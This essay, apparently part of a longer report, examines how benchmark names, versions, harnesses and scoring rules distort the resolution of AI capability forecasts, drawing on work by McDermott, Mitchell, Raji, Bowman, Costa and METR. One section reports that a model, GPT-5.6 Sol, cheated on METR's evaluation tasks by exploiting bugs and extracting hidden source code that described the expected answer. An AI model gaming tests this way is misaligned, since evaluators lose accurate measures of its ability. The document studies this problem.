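AI researchers worried about flattering names long before modern benchmarks existed. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised colleagues for labelling parts of their programs with words like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called *wishful mnemonics*. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs showing, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

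Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the term to benchmarks that researchers name after the skills they hope to test. Her examples include SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). The best systems had already beaten the human scores on all three, and one headline was that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The human scores typically came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for short online tasks. Mitchell argued that these benchmarks test only very limited versions of the abilities in their names, and that systems can find the right answers on many of them through statistical shortcuts.

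She returned to the subject in 2024 with *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a reply to a report of that claim in the journal *Nature*. It describes a system that had learned to identify malignant skin cancers in photographs partly from the presence of a ruler, which was more common in photographs of malignant tumours. Another system did well on a test of logical inference between sentences by learning which keywords tended to accompany which answer. Neither score would have predicted performance on photographs without rulers or sentences without those keywords.

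A system can also do well because its training data contained the test questions or very similar ones. Even without any of these problems, a test that predicts how people perform in real life may not predict how a machine will perform. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a dog, which would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. The test might be excellent for people and still fail to measure intelligence in dogs. Machines could have the opposite problem and pass a test without the ability that people need to pass it.

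### Eight tasks and the whole of language

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed case against general-sounding benchmark names in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

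Raji et al. report that GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and rejected some for practical reasons such as licensing and complicated formats. The main tasks that remained were two about single sentences, two about whether sentences have similar meanings, and four about what follows from a text. All are in English, and they do not systematically cover negation or what speakers imply without saying it. A good score shows that a system can do these tasks, which is a much smaller claim than that it has "general language understanding".

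People made even larger claims about benchmark results. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, has eight tasks, four of which involve answering questions. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on it in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

One of the creators of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that Hindi search terms would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices. Someone who forecast that AI would recognise everyday objects as well as people do would have to specify which people and places they meant.

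Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure a general ability, which seems too strong. Every exam for people is also a small sample of questions, yet some predict later performance quite well. A finite test can support a general claim if its tasks represent the wider ability and its scores predict performance outside the test. GLUE's name is weak evidence that it measures general language understanding because convenience influenced which tasks it includes.

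Even so, a name is poor evidence that a test meets these conditions. Designers choose the name before anyone knows how well the test works, and they would probably choose the same name for a good test and a bad one. A benchmark with "mathematics" in its name almost certainly contains mathematics, but the name is a poor guide to how much of the subject the test covers.

### Jingle and jangle

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a *jingle* error is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and a *jangle* error is assuming that two things are different because their names differ.

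Jingle and jangle errors can both distort a forecaster's record. A jingle error lets a result on one test settle a forecast about something else, while a jangle error can make one success look like several. Suppose someone forecasts that AI will improve at both "reasoning" and "expert knowledge", and judges settle the forecasts with two tests on which models rank almost identically. The forecaster gets credit for two correct forecasts, but the second adds little evidence of foresight.

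ARC is a clear case of jingle, because two unrelated benchmarks share the name and both have "reasoning" in their full titles. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, from the Allen Institute for AI, consists of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now usually called ARC-AGI, consists of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Guessing gets about a quarter of the science questions right if each has four options, but practically none of the puzzles, since even a three-by-three grid in ten colours can have a billion different patterns. "AI beats humans on ARC" could therefore describe two very different achievements.

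Other well-known names can mislead without any such coincidence:

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | What the score counts | A forecast it could wrongly settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | Choose one of four answers to exam questions in 57 subjects | Correct choices | AI will understand language as well as an educated adult |
| HumanEval | Write 164 short Python functions from descriptions | Functions that pass automatic tests | AI will program as well as a professional |
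| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene | Correct choices | AI will have common sense |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions that have known answers | Correct answers | AI will be able to do any scholar's job |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Choose answers to school science questions | Correct choices | AI will reason as well as a scientist |
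| ARC-AGI, original edition | Infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it | Grids that are exactly right | AI will have general intelligence |

Each of these scores could be good evidence for a narrower forecast. HumanEval, for example, is a reasonable test of whether AI can write short, self-contained functions. The "human" in its name refers to the people who wrote the problems by hand, and the score doesn't compare AI with human programmers. Humanity's Last Exam contains only questions that somebody can already answer, but much of a scholar's work is on open questions.

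The format also affects what a percentage means. A system that knows the answers to half of MMLU's four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 62.5%, but it would score about 50% if the same questions required written answers. A forecast that AI will "know 60% of an expert's curriculum" would therefore come true on the multiple-choice version but fail on the written one, even though the system knows the same amount.

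Difficulty matters in the same way. Burden uses mazes to distinguish test performance from capability. Suppose a system can solve every maze up to ten squares wide and none that are wider. It scores 80% on a test in which 80% of the mazes are that small, and 30% on a test in which 30% are. Burden would rather report the largest maze the system can reliably solve, because that figure doesn't change with the mix of tasks. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete has a similar aim. Readers are also less likely to be misled by a benchmark's name when a forecast is about the size or length of a task, although someone still has to choose which tasks to test.

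### The same score for different work

Systems with identical scores on similar-sounding tests may have very different abilities. The best OSWorld score in 2025 was 72.6%, meaning that a system completed that share of the benchmark's simple desktop tasks. Suppose another test of desktop work used longer tasks and gave points for each completed step. A system that finished 20% of those tasks and earned an average of about 66% of the points on the rest would also score 72.6%. The first result would support a forecast that AI would complete most desktop tasks without help, while the second would count against it.

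A benchmark that gives partial credit can show progress on long tasks well before a system finishes any of them. But an employer who needs a form submitted gets little from a system that fills in two thirds of it, so a resolver should look for the rate of full completion before settling a forecast about finished work.

The names of scoring methods cause jingle errors too. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a single-author preprint, catalogues 195 benchmarks for AI safety and compares how they calculate their scores. Some of the differences are large:

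| Familiar label | In one benchmark | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | SimpleQA: correct short answers to factual questions | RuLES: obedience to explicit rules |
| Refusal | SafetyPrompts: refusing harmful requests | OR-Bench: refusing safe requests by mistake |
| Safety score | NESSiE: not revealing forbidden information | MedSafetyBench: a weighted score for medical safety |

A 95% refusal rate would be a good result on the first benchmark and a terrible one on the second, so a forecaster who predicts that "leading models will refuse at least 95% of the time" needs to specify the kind of request.

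Solanke also found jangle errors within single benchmarks, where several headline scores come from almost the same procedure. NESSiE reports how often a model keeps forbidden information secret, how often it gives out permitted information, and how often it does both on a matched pair of tasks. A model that refuses everything gets 100% for safety and 0% for helpfulness. A model that scores 90% on both safety and helpfulness could have a joint score anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on whether its failures fall on the same pairs. Someone forecasting that a model will be "safe and helpful" needs the joint score.

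The catalogue's good examples show that shared labels can hide different methods, but Solanke did not count how often they do.

### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues provide better evidence about how often a benchmark comes with reasons to believe that it measures the ability it names. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a language model, reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then selected the final 445 by hand and recorded how each article defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

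| What the article contained | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence or an argument that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Some random sampling of tasks | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results | 16.0% |

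The reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. If researchers don't agree on what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" is, a benchmark's name can't settle a forecast about it, even if the test works as intended.

The lack of uncertainty estimates matters for forecasts with a threshold. On a test with 300 independent questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A system that scores 87% has passed an 85% threshold, but it might not pass on another 300 questions of the same kind.

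These figures describe what the articles reported, so they can't show how many of the benchmarks are invalid. A benchmark may measure an ability well even if its makers never argued that it does, and the arguments that articles do give may be bad. The classifications also involved judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including some that forecasters use.

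Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K shows how a test can be valid for one claim and doubtful for another. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions. But solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and systems did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had appeared in their training data. The reviewers recommend more clarity when people use results on "math problems" to make claims about "logical reasoning". A forecaster could reasonably use GSM8K, ideally with the new questions, to score a prediction that AI would solve school mathematics problems, but could not rely on it alone to score a prediction that AI would reason logically.

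Complaints about benchmarks have become much more common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of which appeared after the start of 2023. The researchers deliberately looked for criticism, so the count doesn't show how many benchmarks are good. They also note that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks for decisions such as which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A misleading name can therefore affect how governments regulate a model, as well as how forecasters score a prediction.

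### Failures can mislead as well

A benchmark's name can also lead people to infer an inability, as when a system does badly on a test called X and they conclude that AI cannot do X. Bowman argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that language researchers had become so wary of hype that they often exaggerated systems' limitations.

One of his examples concerns SQuAD, in which a system answers questions about a passage. In 2017 Jia and Liang automatically added text to the passages in a way that fooled the systems of the time but not people. Other researchers later cited this as a weakness of "current deep learning systems", though newer systems had already become much more resistant:

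| System | Year | Original SQuAD | The two altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 and 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 and 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 and 77 |

The shortfall from a perfect score on the altered versions fell from 61 and 50 points to 31 and 23 in two years. The original finding was correct and supports Mitchell's warning about SQuAD's name, but it was about particular systems and went out of date.

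Bowman checked how common such delays were by sampling ten papers on language models from a 2021 conference. None of them covered a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Someone who used that year's research papers to settle a forecast for 2021 could therefore have compared it with the abilities of 2018 models. Mitchell was also judging the systems of the time when she said in 2021 that AI was still far from matching the general human abilities that benchmarks are named after. Her argument about names doesn't depend on that still being true.

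Some tests produce low scores by design. To build an *adversarial* test set, researchers collect questions that a chosen system gets wrong. Suppose one system answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly and another answers 55%. If researchers build a separate test from each system's mistakes, both systems score zero on their own test. Bowman notes that the same method would work on people, because even careful people sometimes disagree with the majority about the right answer. Yet he found researchers citing results from adversarial tests as evidence that language models ignore negation. Humanity's Last Exam has a milder form of the problem. Its early scores were low partly because its makers rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

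The word "understand" also makes forecasts hard to score. A forecast that AI will "understand English" might be about what a system can do or about what goes on inside it, and test results can directly settle only the first. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it. But under that definition, a program could translate perfectly without grasping any meaning, so the argument doesn't predict how well a system will do on a text-based task.

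Bowman's criticism doesn't contradict the sceptics' main point, since he agrees that hype is harmful and gives an exaggerated claim of human parity in machine translation as an example. If a test turns out not to measure the ability in its name, a resolver can't conclude from a high or low score whether AI has that ability.

### Scores that rise and fall together

A more serious challenge to the sceptical view is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks' names have little in common. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. Scores on *BBH*, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had a correlation of 0.96 (out of a maximum of 1) with scores on *MMLU-Pro*, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven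 subgroups of models they checked.

If we treat this as an ordinary linear correlation, a model's BBH score predicts its MMLU-Pro score with a typical error of about 0.28 standard deviations. If MMLU-Pro scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the typical error would be about three points, compared with ten from guessing the average. Other pairs are less closely related. The correlation between the leaderboard's tests of following instructions and of reasoning about stories was only 0.32, so using one score to predict the other would reduce the typical error from ten points to about 9.5.

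Sha and Zhao summarise such patterns with a number they call *effective dimensionality*, which estimates how many separate things a set of tests measures:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the share of the differences between models that lies along one independent direction. The result would be 6 if the six tests measured six unrelated abilities equally, because each share would be 1/6, and it would be 1 if a single ability explained all the differences. The six leaderboard scores give 1.7, so they are more like two independent measurements than six.

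Labels within a benchmark can also overstate its variety. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, lists 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found only seven distinct groups. The estimate depends on the level of detail in the data. For MMLU-Pro, the scores in the 14 subjects give an effective dimensionality of 1.1, while the answers to individual questions give 6.8. Sha and Zhao treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound for spotting duplication, and it shouldn't be read as a count of abilities.

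These findings are useful to a forecaster who cares about the general level of AI, because a high BBH score is good evidence that a model is strong overall, even if "reasoning" is the wrong word for what BBH tests. The findings are less useful for settling a forecast about a particular ability.

A correlation between scores on two tests shows how models compare with each other and doesn't show what level any of them has reached. If every model scored 40 points lower on the second test than on the first, the correlation would be perfect, but a model that scored 90% on the first would score only 50% on the second. A forecast that AI will reach 80% on the second test would not have come true.

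The best model overall may also be far from the best at a given task. The model with the highest simple average of the six scores ranked 441st of the 4,576 models on MATH, the benchmark of contest problems. When Sha and Zhao randomly changed the weights of the six benchmarks, a different model came first 38% of the time.

The correlation between two benchmarks can reverse in a smaller group of models. Across all the models, scores on MATH and on *MuSR*, the test of reasoning about stories, had a correlation of 0.50. In a selected group of 188 models, it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, which affects both scores. They also prove that within such a group, no average of the two scores can have a correlation above 0.42 with both of them. An average that weights the two scores equally, after putting them on the same scale, has a correlation of √((1 − 0.64) / 2) = 0.42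 with each, so a single number for "reasoning" would be a poor measure of both abilities.

Model size also makes it hard to say what the shared factor is. Kearns, who co-wrote the review of 445 benchmarks, tried to separate size from ability in a master's thesis at Oxford. Social scientists usually explain test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Applied to language models, this method tends to find one dominant "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have instead predicted scores from size or from combinations of other scores, but they leave out measurement error. Kearns combined the two:

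model size → abilities → benchmark scores, with measurement error

In this model, size influences the abilities without being one of them. Kearns reports that the model fits a large set of leaderboard results better than the social-science method, and predicts results on tests left out of the calculation better than the computer-science method. This is progress on the sceptics' question, because predicting results on unseen tests supports a capability estimate in a way that a benchmark's name cannot. But the unseen tests were also benchmarks, so they can't show on their own whether an estimated ability predicts success at work. Sha and Zhao also warn that analyses of combined scores, including Kearns', can overstate the number of separate abilities.

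A benchmark's correlation with general capability can also show that its name is misleading. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks often rise with general capability. If so, a forecast that models will become "safer" could appear to come true just because they became more capable.

When settling forecasts, it is reasonable to use a correlated score only as indirect evidence. If someone forecast an MMLU-Pro score and only a BBH score is available, the BBH score can show roughly what to expect, but settling the forecast would still require running MMLU-Pro.

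### Reading a benchmark before using it

Bean and colleagues wrote their checklist for people who build benchmarks, but much of it also works for people who resolve forecasts. Suppose someone forecast that AI would program as well as a professional by the end of 2026, and a developer reports a score of 95% on HumanEval. A resolver could take these steps before using the score:

1. Write down what the forecast ability includes, without looking at the benchmark. Professional programmers write new code, but they also read other people's code, find out what a client wants and keep large programs working for years.
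2. Read some of the tasks and describe the result without using the benchmark's name, as McDermott suggested for G0034. "The system wrote about 156 of 164 short Python functions correctly" is a much smaller claim than "AI matches human programmers".
3. Find out what earns a point. The resolver needs to know whether partly correct work counts, how many attempts the system had and what score guessing would produce.
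4. Find out how the makers chose the tasks. Tasks that were merely easy to collect may leave out important parts of the ability, and tasks chosen because earlier systems failed them may make AI look weaker than it is.
5. Look for a link between the score and anything outside the test. Useful evidence would include results on newly written problems or on the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified.
6. Record which system took the test and when. A failure from 2024 is poor evidence about a system from 2026.
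7. Limit the verdict to what the evidence supports. The HumanEval score shows that AI could write short functions from clear descriptions. If the resolver can't find any evidence about the rest of a programmer's work, the forecast should stay open and not be marked wrong.

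## What to do when the benchmark changes before the forecast is due

Between a forecast and its due date, a benchmark's makers may correct its answers, replace some tasks, change the software that runs it or stop running it. The resolver then has to decide which result, if any, settles a forecast made about the earlier version.

People bet money on such decisions. Confused comments on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets, prompted a practitioner to write *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post that describes a score as the output of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring together. The same idea underlies the score equation in Costa, which in full is:

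Y(m, b, v, p, r, j, t) = h(b, v)[θ(m, t); p, r, j] + error

*Y* is the score, θ is the ability of model *m*, *b* is the benchmark, *v* is its version and *t* is the date. *p* is the protocol (which includes the harness), *r* is the computing resources and *j* is the judge.

A forecast of "90% on FrontierMath" specifies only *b* and a threshold. If *v*, *p*, *r* or *j* changes before the due date, the same model can get a different score.

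### An audit of 62 systems

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, concluded that the public record couldn't support such a forecast, and audited the record instead. His evidence runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems and 144 dated events: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 other events, such as corrections and changes of method. He chose the systems partly to suit his original analysis, so his percentages describe only his sample.

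He had hoped to relate the computation used to train a system to the length of task it can complete, but only seven of the 62 systems had public figures for both. Of the 71 numerical results in the record, 52 came from METR's task-length measurements. If METR's tasks are unusual in some way, most of the record is affected.

Costa then tested whether scores from two versions of a benchmark can be joined into one series. For systems that have taken both versions, he fitted a straight line:

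new score = α + β × old score + error

If the slope β is 1, the new version moves every score by the same amount, and a resolver can convert an old forecast by adding α. The new version widens the differences between systems if β is greater than 1 and narrows them if β is less than 1.

Costa's main example is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new version that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and used different testing software. For seven systems measured on both versions, Costa found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to multiplying by about 2.3 on the new one.

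### What the slope does to an old forecast

Suppose someone forecast that the longest time horizon would reach eight hours on the old version by the end of 2026. The two versions roughly agree at one hour, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes on the old version and 60 on the new. If one hour means the same on both, eight hours on the old version corresponds to 8^1.206, or about 12 hours, on the new one. A system that scored nine hours on the new version would seem to have beaten the forecast but would have scored only about 6.2 hours on the old version.

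Below one hour, the error goes the other way. A forecast of ten minutes on the old version corresponds to about seven on the new one, so a system that met the forecast could seem to have missed it. Although the models had not changed, METR's estimate for one edition of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

Lower scores for old models and higher scores for new ones make progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Anyone who had predicted a 165-day doubling time would now seem too cautious, even if progress on the old tasks had exactly matched their forecast.

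The slope is uncertain. Across Costa's interval, eight hours on the old version converts to between 8.4 and 18 hours on the new one. METR's January table lists seven models with both estimates, and fitting a line to them by the same method gives a slope of about 1.26. Costa's slope may differ because he took his figures in August, after METR had corrected a statistical mistake. He calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would require about 31 systems measured on both versions.

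His second comparison shows that the answer can depend on the scale. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 on ordinary percentages but 0.98 on the *logit* scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is bigger than one from 50% to 55%.

The choice between the percentage slope and the logit slope matters most near the top of a test. Suppose 80% on MMLU corresponds to 60% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast of 98% on MMLU would then become 84% on MMLU-Pro by the percentage slope and 95% by the logit slope. Six systems are too few to determine which is right. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so Costa treats the comparison as a test of the method and doesn't claim that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

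### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Systems score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for OpenAI's leading model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

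| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 spent on the run that scored 62.7%.

Suppose a question asked, without naming a harness, whether any system would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. The Provider Adapter result meets that threshold, while the Standard result is still 27 points short. A resolver could argue for Yes because the question said "any system", or wait because the scores forecasters had seen when they answered came from a plain harness.

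OpenAI had already argued against the plain harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, as it does in OpenAI's products. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirmed that these settings greatly affect scores. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it.

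A comparison between two models is fair only if both used the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. This made the gain appear to be 92 points, but it was 55 when both models used the Standard harness.

### FrontierMath before and after its corrections

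Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them private. On 12 June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 of these problems and removed seven, leaving 43, including 41 private ones. Across all of FrontierMath, 42% of the problems had errors.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original set, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Astra scored 98% on the corrected set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The corrections could in theory account for most of this rise, but not for the last 25 points. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% is 18 out of 48. Even if it had failed all 19 faulty problems and would have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%, on the corrected set.

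The errors may also have made some forecasts impossible to meet. If no correct answer could earn a point on the 19 faulty problems, and all 19 were private, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 60% on the original set. In that case, a forecast of 70% would have failed however good AI became. Correct answers may still have earned points on some of the faulty problems, so the true limit was probably higher.

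Correcting a benchmark's errors matters less for forecasts of which system will lead than for forecasts of scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a copy of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

Some smaller changes came without a new edition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a tenfold increase, in November 2025, in the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) a model could use. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who had forecast FrontierMath scores for the end of that year, could not have known about the increase. Their median forecast was almost exactly right, but some may have predicted the score correctly despite being wrong about both the models and the token limit.

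### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring procedure can matter even more than the tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such runs:

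| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

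A forecast that Sol would reach 16 hours resolves No under the usual rule and Yes under the other two. The usual rule has the advantage that METR adopted it before seeing Sol's results. But 16 hours is well inside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A resolver could reasonably resolve a question about METR's standard estimate as No and leave a question about Sol's ability open.

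The ranking changes too, unlike in the FrontierMath correction. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under the usual rule. Under the most lenient rule, Sol would be far ahead of both.

Published time horizons can also change without any new runs. METR estimates them by fitting a statistical model to pass/fail results on about 230 tasks (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in this step (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Question writers should therefore specify whether the first published figure counts or the latest one as of the due date.

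### Did the SWE-bench Verified forecast miss?

The survey's median forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points above the best score of 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* raised the possibility that the benchmark itself accounted for part of this gap. OpenAI had created this edition of the benchmark, so in this audit it was criticizing its own work.

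At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One rejected any solution that lacked a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for. The remaining seven had other faults.

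If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Neither the 88% forecast nor the *AI 2027* forecast of 85% by mid-2025 could then ever have come true.

A system may still pass a flawed test if it happens to choose the function name that the test requires, or remembers it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82 flawed ones, at most 51 problems were out of reach, and the highest possible score was at least 89.8%. A system that solved the same 31 could have reached 88% by also solving 409 of the 418 problems outside the 82, though that would have been very hard.

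Systems may also have passed some of the flawed problems by remembering the answers. On one of them, GPT-5.2's reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was repairing. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problem descriptions, so they had seen at least some of the material in training. Remembered answers may therefore have raised the 80.9% score, while tests that rejected correct answers may have lowered it.

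The best system needed about 36 more passes to reach 88%. Engineers could read its failed attempts on the flawed problems and count the correct repairs. If they found at least 36, the forecast would have been right about how many problems AI could repair, setting aside the help the system got from memory. Without that count, we can't tell from the score whether progress was slower than the respondents expected.

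The forecast of the score was still too high. Respondents were predicting the result of a real test, so they had to allow for flaws in its marking. However, the error is only weak evidence that they overestimated AI capability.

### Five ways to settle the forecast

The simplest rule is to **hold to the version named** in the forecast. People who judge by exact wording favour it because the forecaster chose the test before anyone knew the result. Under this rule, the SWE-bench Verified question clearly resolves No. However, a system can lose points for correct answers. The rule also fails if nobody runs the old version any more, which becomes likely once its makers have published a better one. A version number alone wouldn't have settled the ARC-AGI-3 question, because both results came from the same benchmark.

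People who measure distance and pace have more reason to **convert between versions**, since they need one continuous series. If the testers have kept the systems' answers, the best method is often to rescore them on the tasks that both versions share. Epoch AI did something similar in January 2026, when it regraded saved answers to one faulty problem. A statistical link like Costa's is more widely available but much less certain. He recommends choosing a group of systems that covers the whole range of old scores and testing them on both versions.

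Switching to another benchmark is riskier than converting between editions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to a secondary report, NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. A resolver who had moved a forecast to the new benchmark would soon have faced the same problem.

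A third option is to **void the question**, as the AI Digest organisers did with their question on persuasion. This fits the exact-wording view when the criteria have no fallback rule, because any other verdict would require inventing one afterwards. But voiding can distort a forecaster's record. Benchmark makers often replace a test because AI has nearly mastered it, so the voided questions may mostly be those where progress was fastest. Suppose a cautious forecaster is wrong on 10 of 20 questions, all because AI improved faster than expected. If organisers void eight of those 10, the forecaster's record will show only two errors in 12 questions.

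Judges who grade forecasts on a scale can more easily **report both results**, because they don't need a single verdict. ARC Prize now publishes labelled scores for both harnesses. Sceptics about benchmark names should like this too, since a gap of 37 points between harnesses is a strong reason not to treat either score as the model's "reasoning ability". The drawback is that a probability forecast no longer has a single outcome to be scored against. Someone who gave a 70% chance to a score of at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would get a Brier score of 0.09 with the Provider Adapter harness and, if no Standard result reached 90% in time, 0.49 with the Standard one. People can also quote whichever result they prefer. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at 99.9%, without mentioning the harness in the same passage.

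The last option is to **estimate what the retired test would have shown**. In January 2024, one forecaster predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete six of 12 METR tasks and one of five tasks from an Anthropic safety policy. Both sets of tasks had gone out of use by the time he graded his predictions. He marked both correct. The first grade was a best guess, and he gave the second because a newer Claude model would probably have completed at least one of the five tasks.

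Estimating the missing result saves forecasts that would otherwise be lost, and it suits people who accept graded judgement. But forecasters who estimate their own missing results can easily be too generous. It would be better for someone else to make the estimate and state it as a probability. If an independent judge thinks it 85% likely that the test would have shown success, a forecast of 70% gets an expected Brier score of 0.85 × 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.49 = 0.15. If the forecaster simply claimed success, the same forecast would get a better score of 0.09.

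Sceptics would object that all five rules are about the test. If the forecast was about an ability, such as doing a mathematician's research, sceptics would leave it unresolved whichever version of FrontierMath the resolver used.

### Writing the rule in advance

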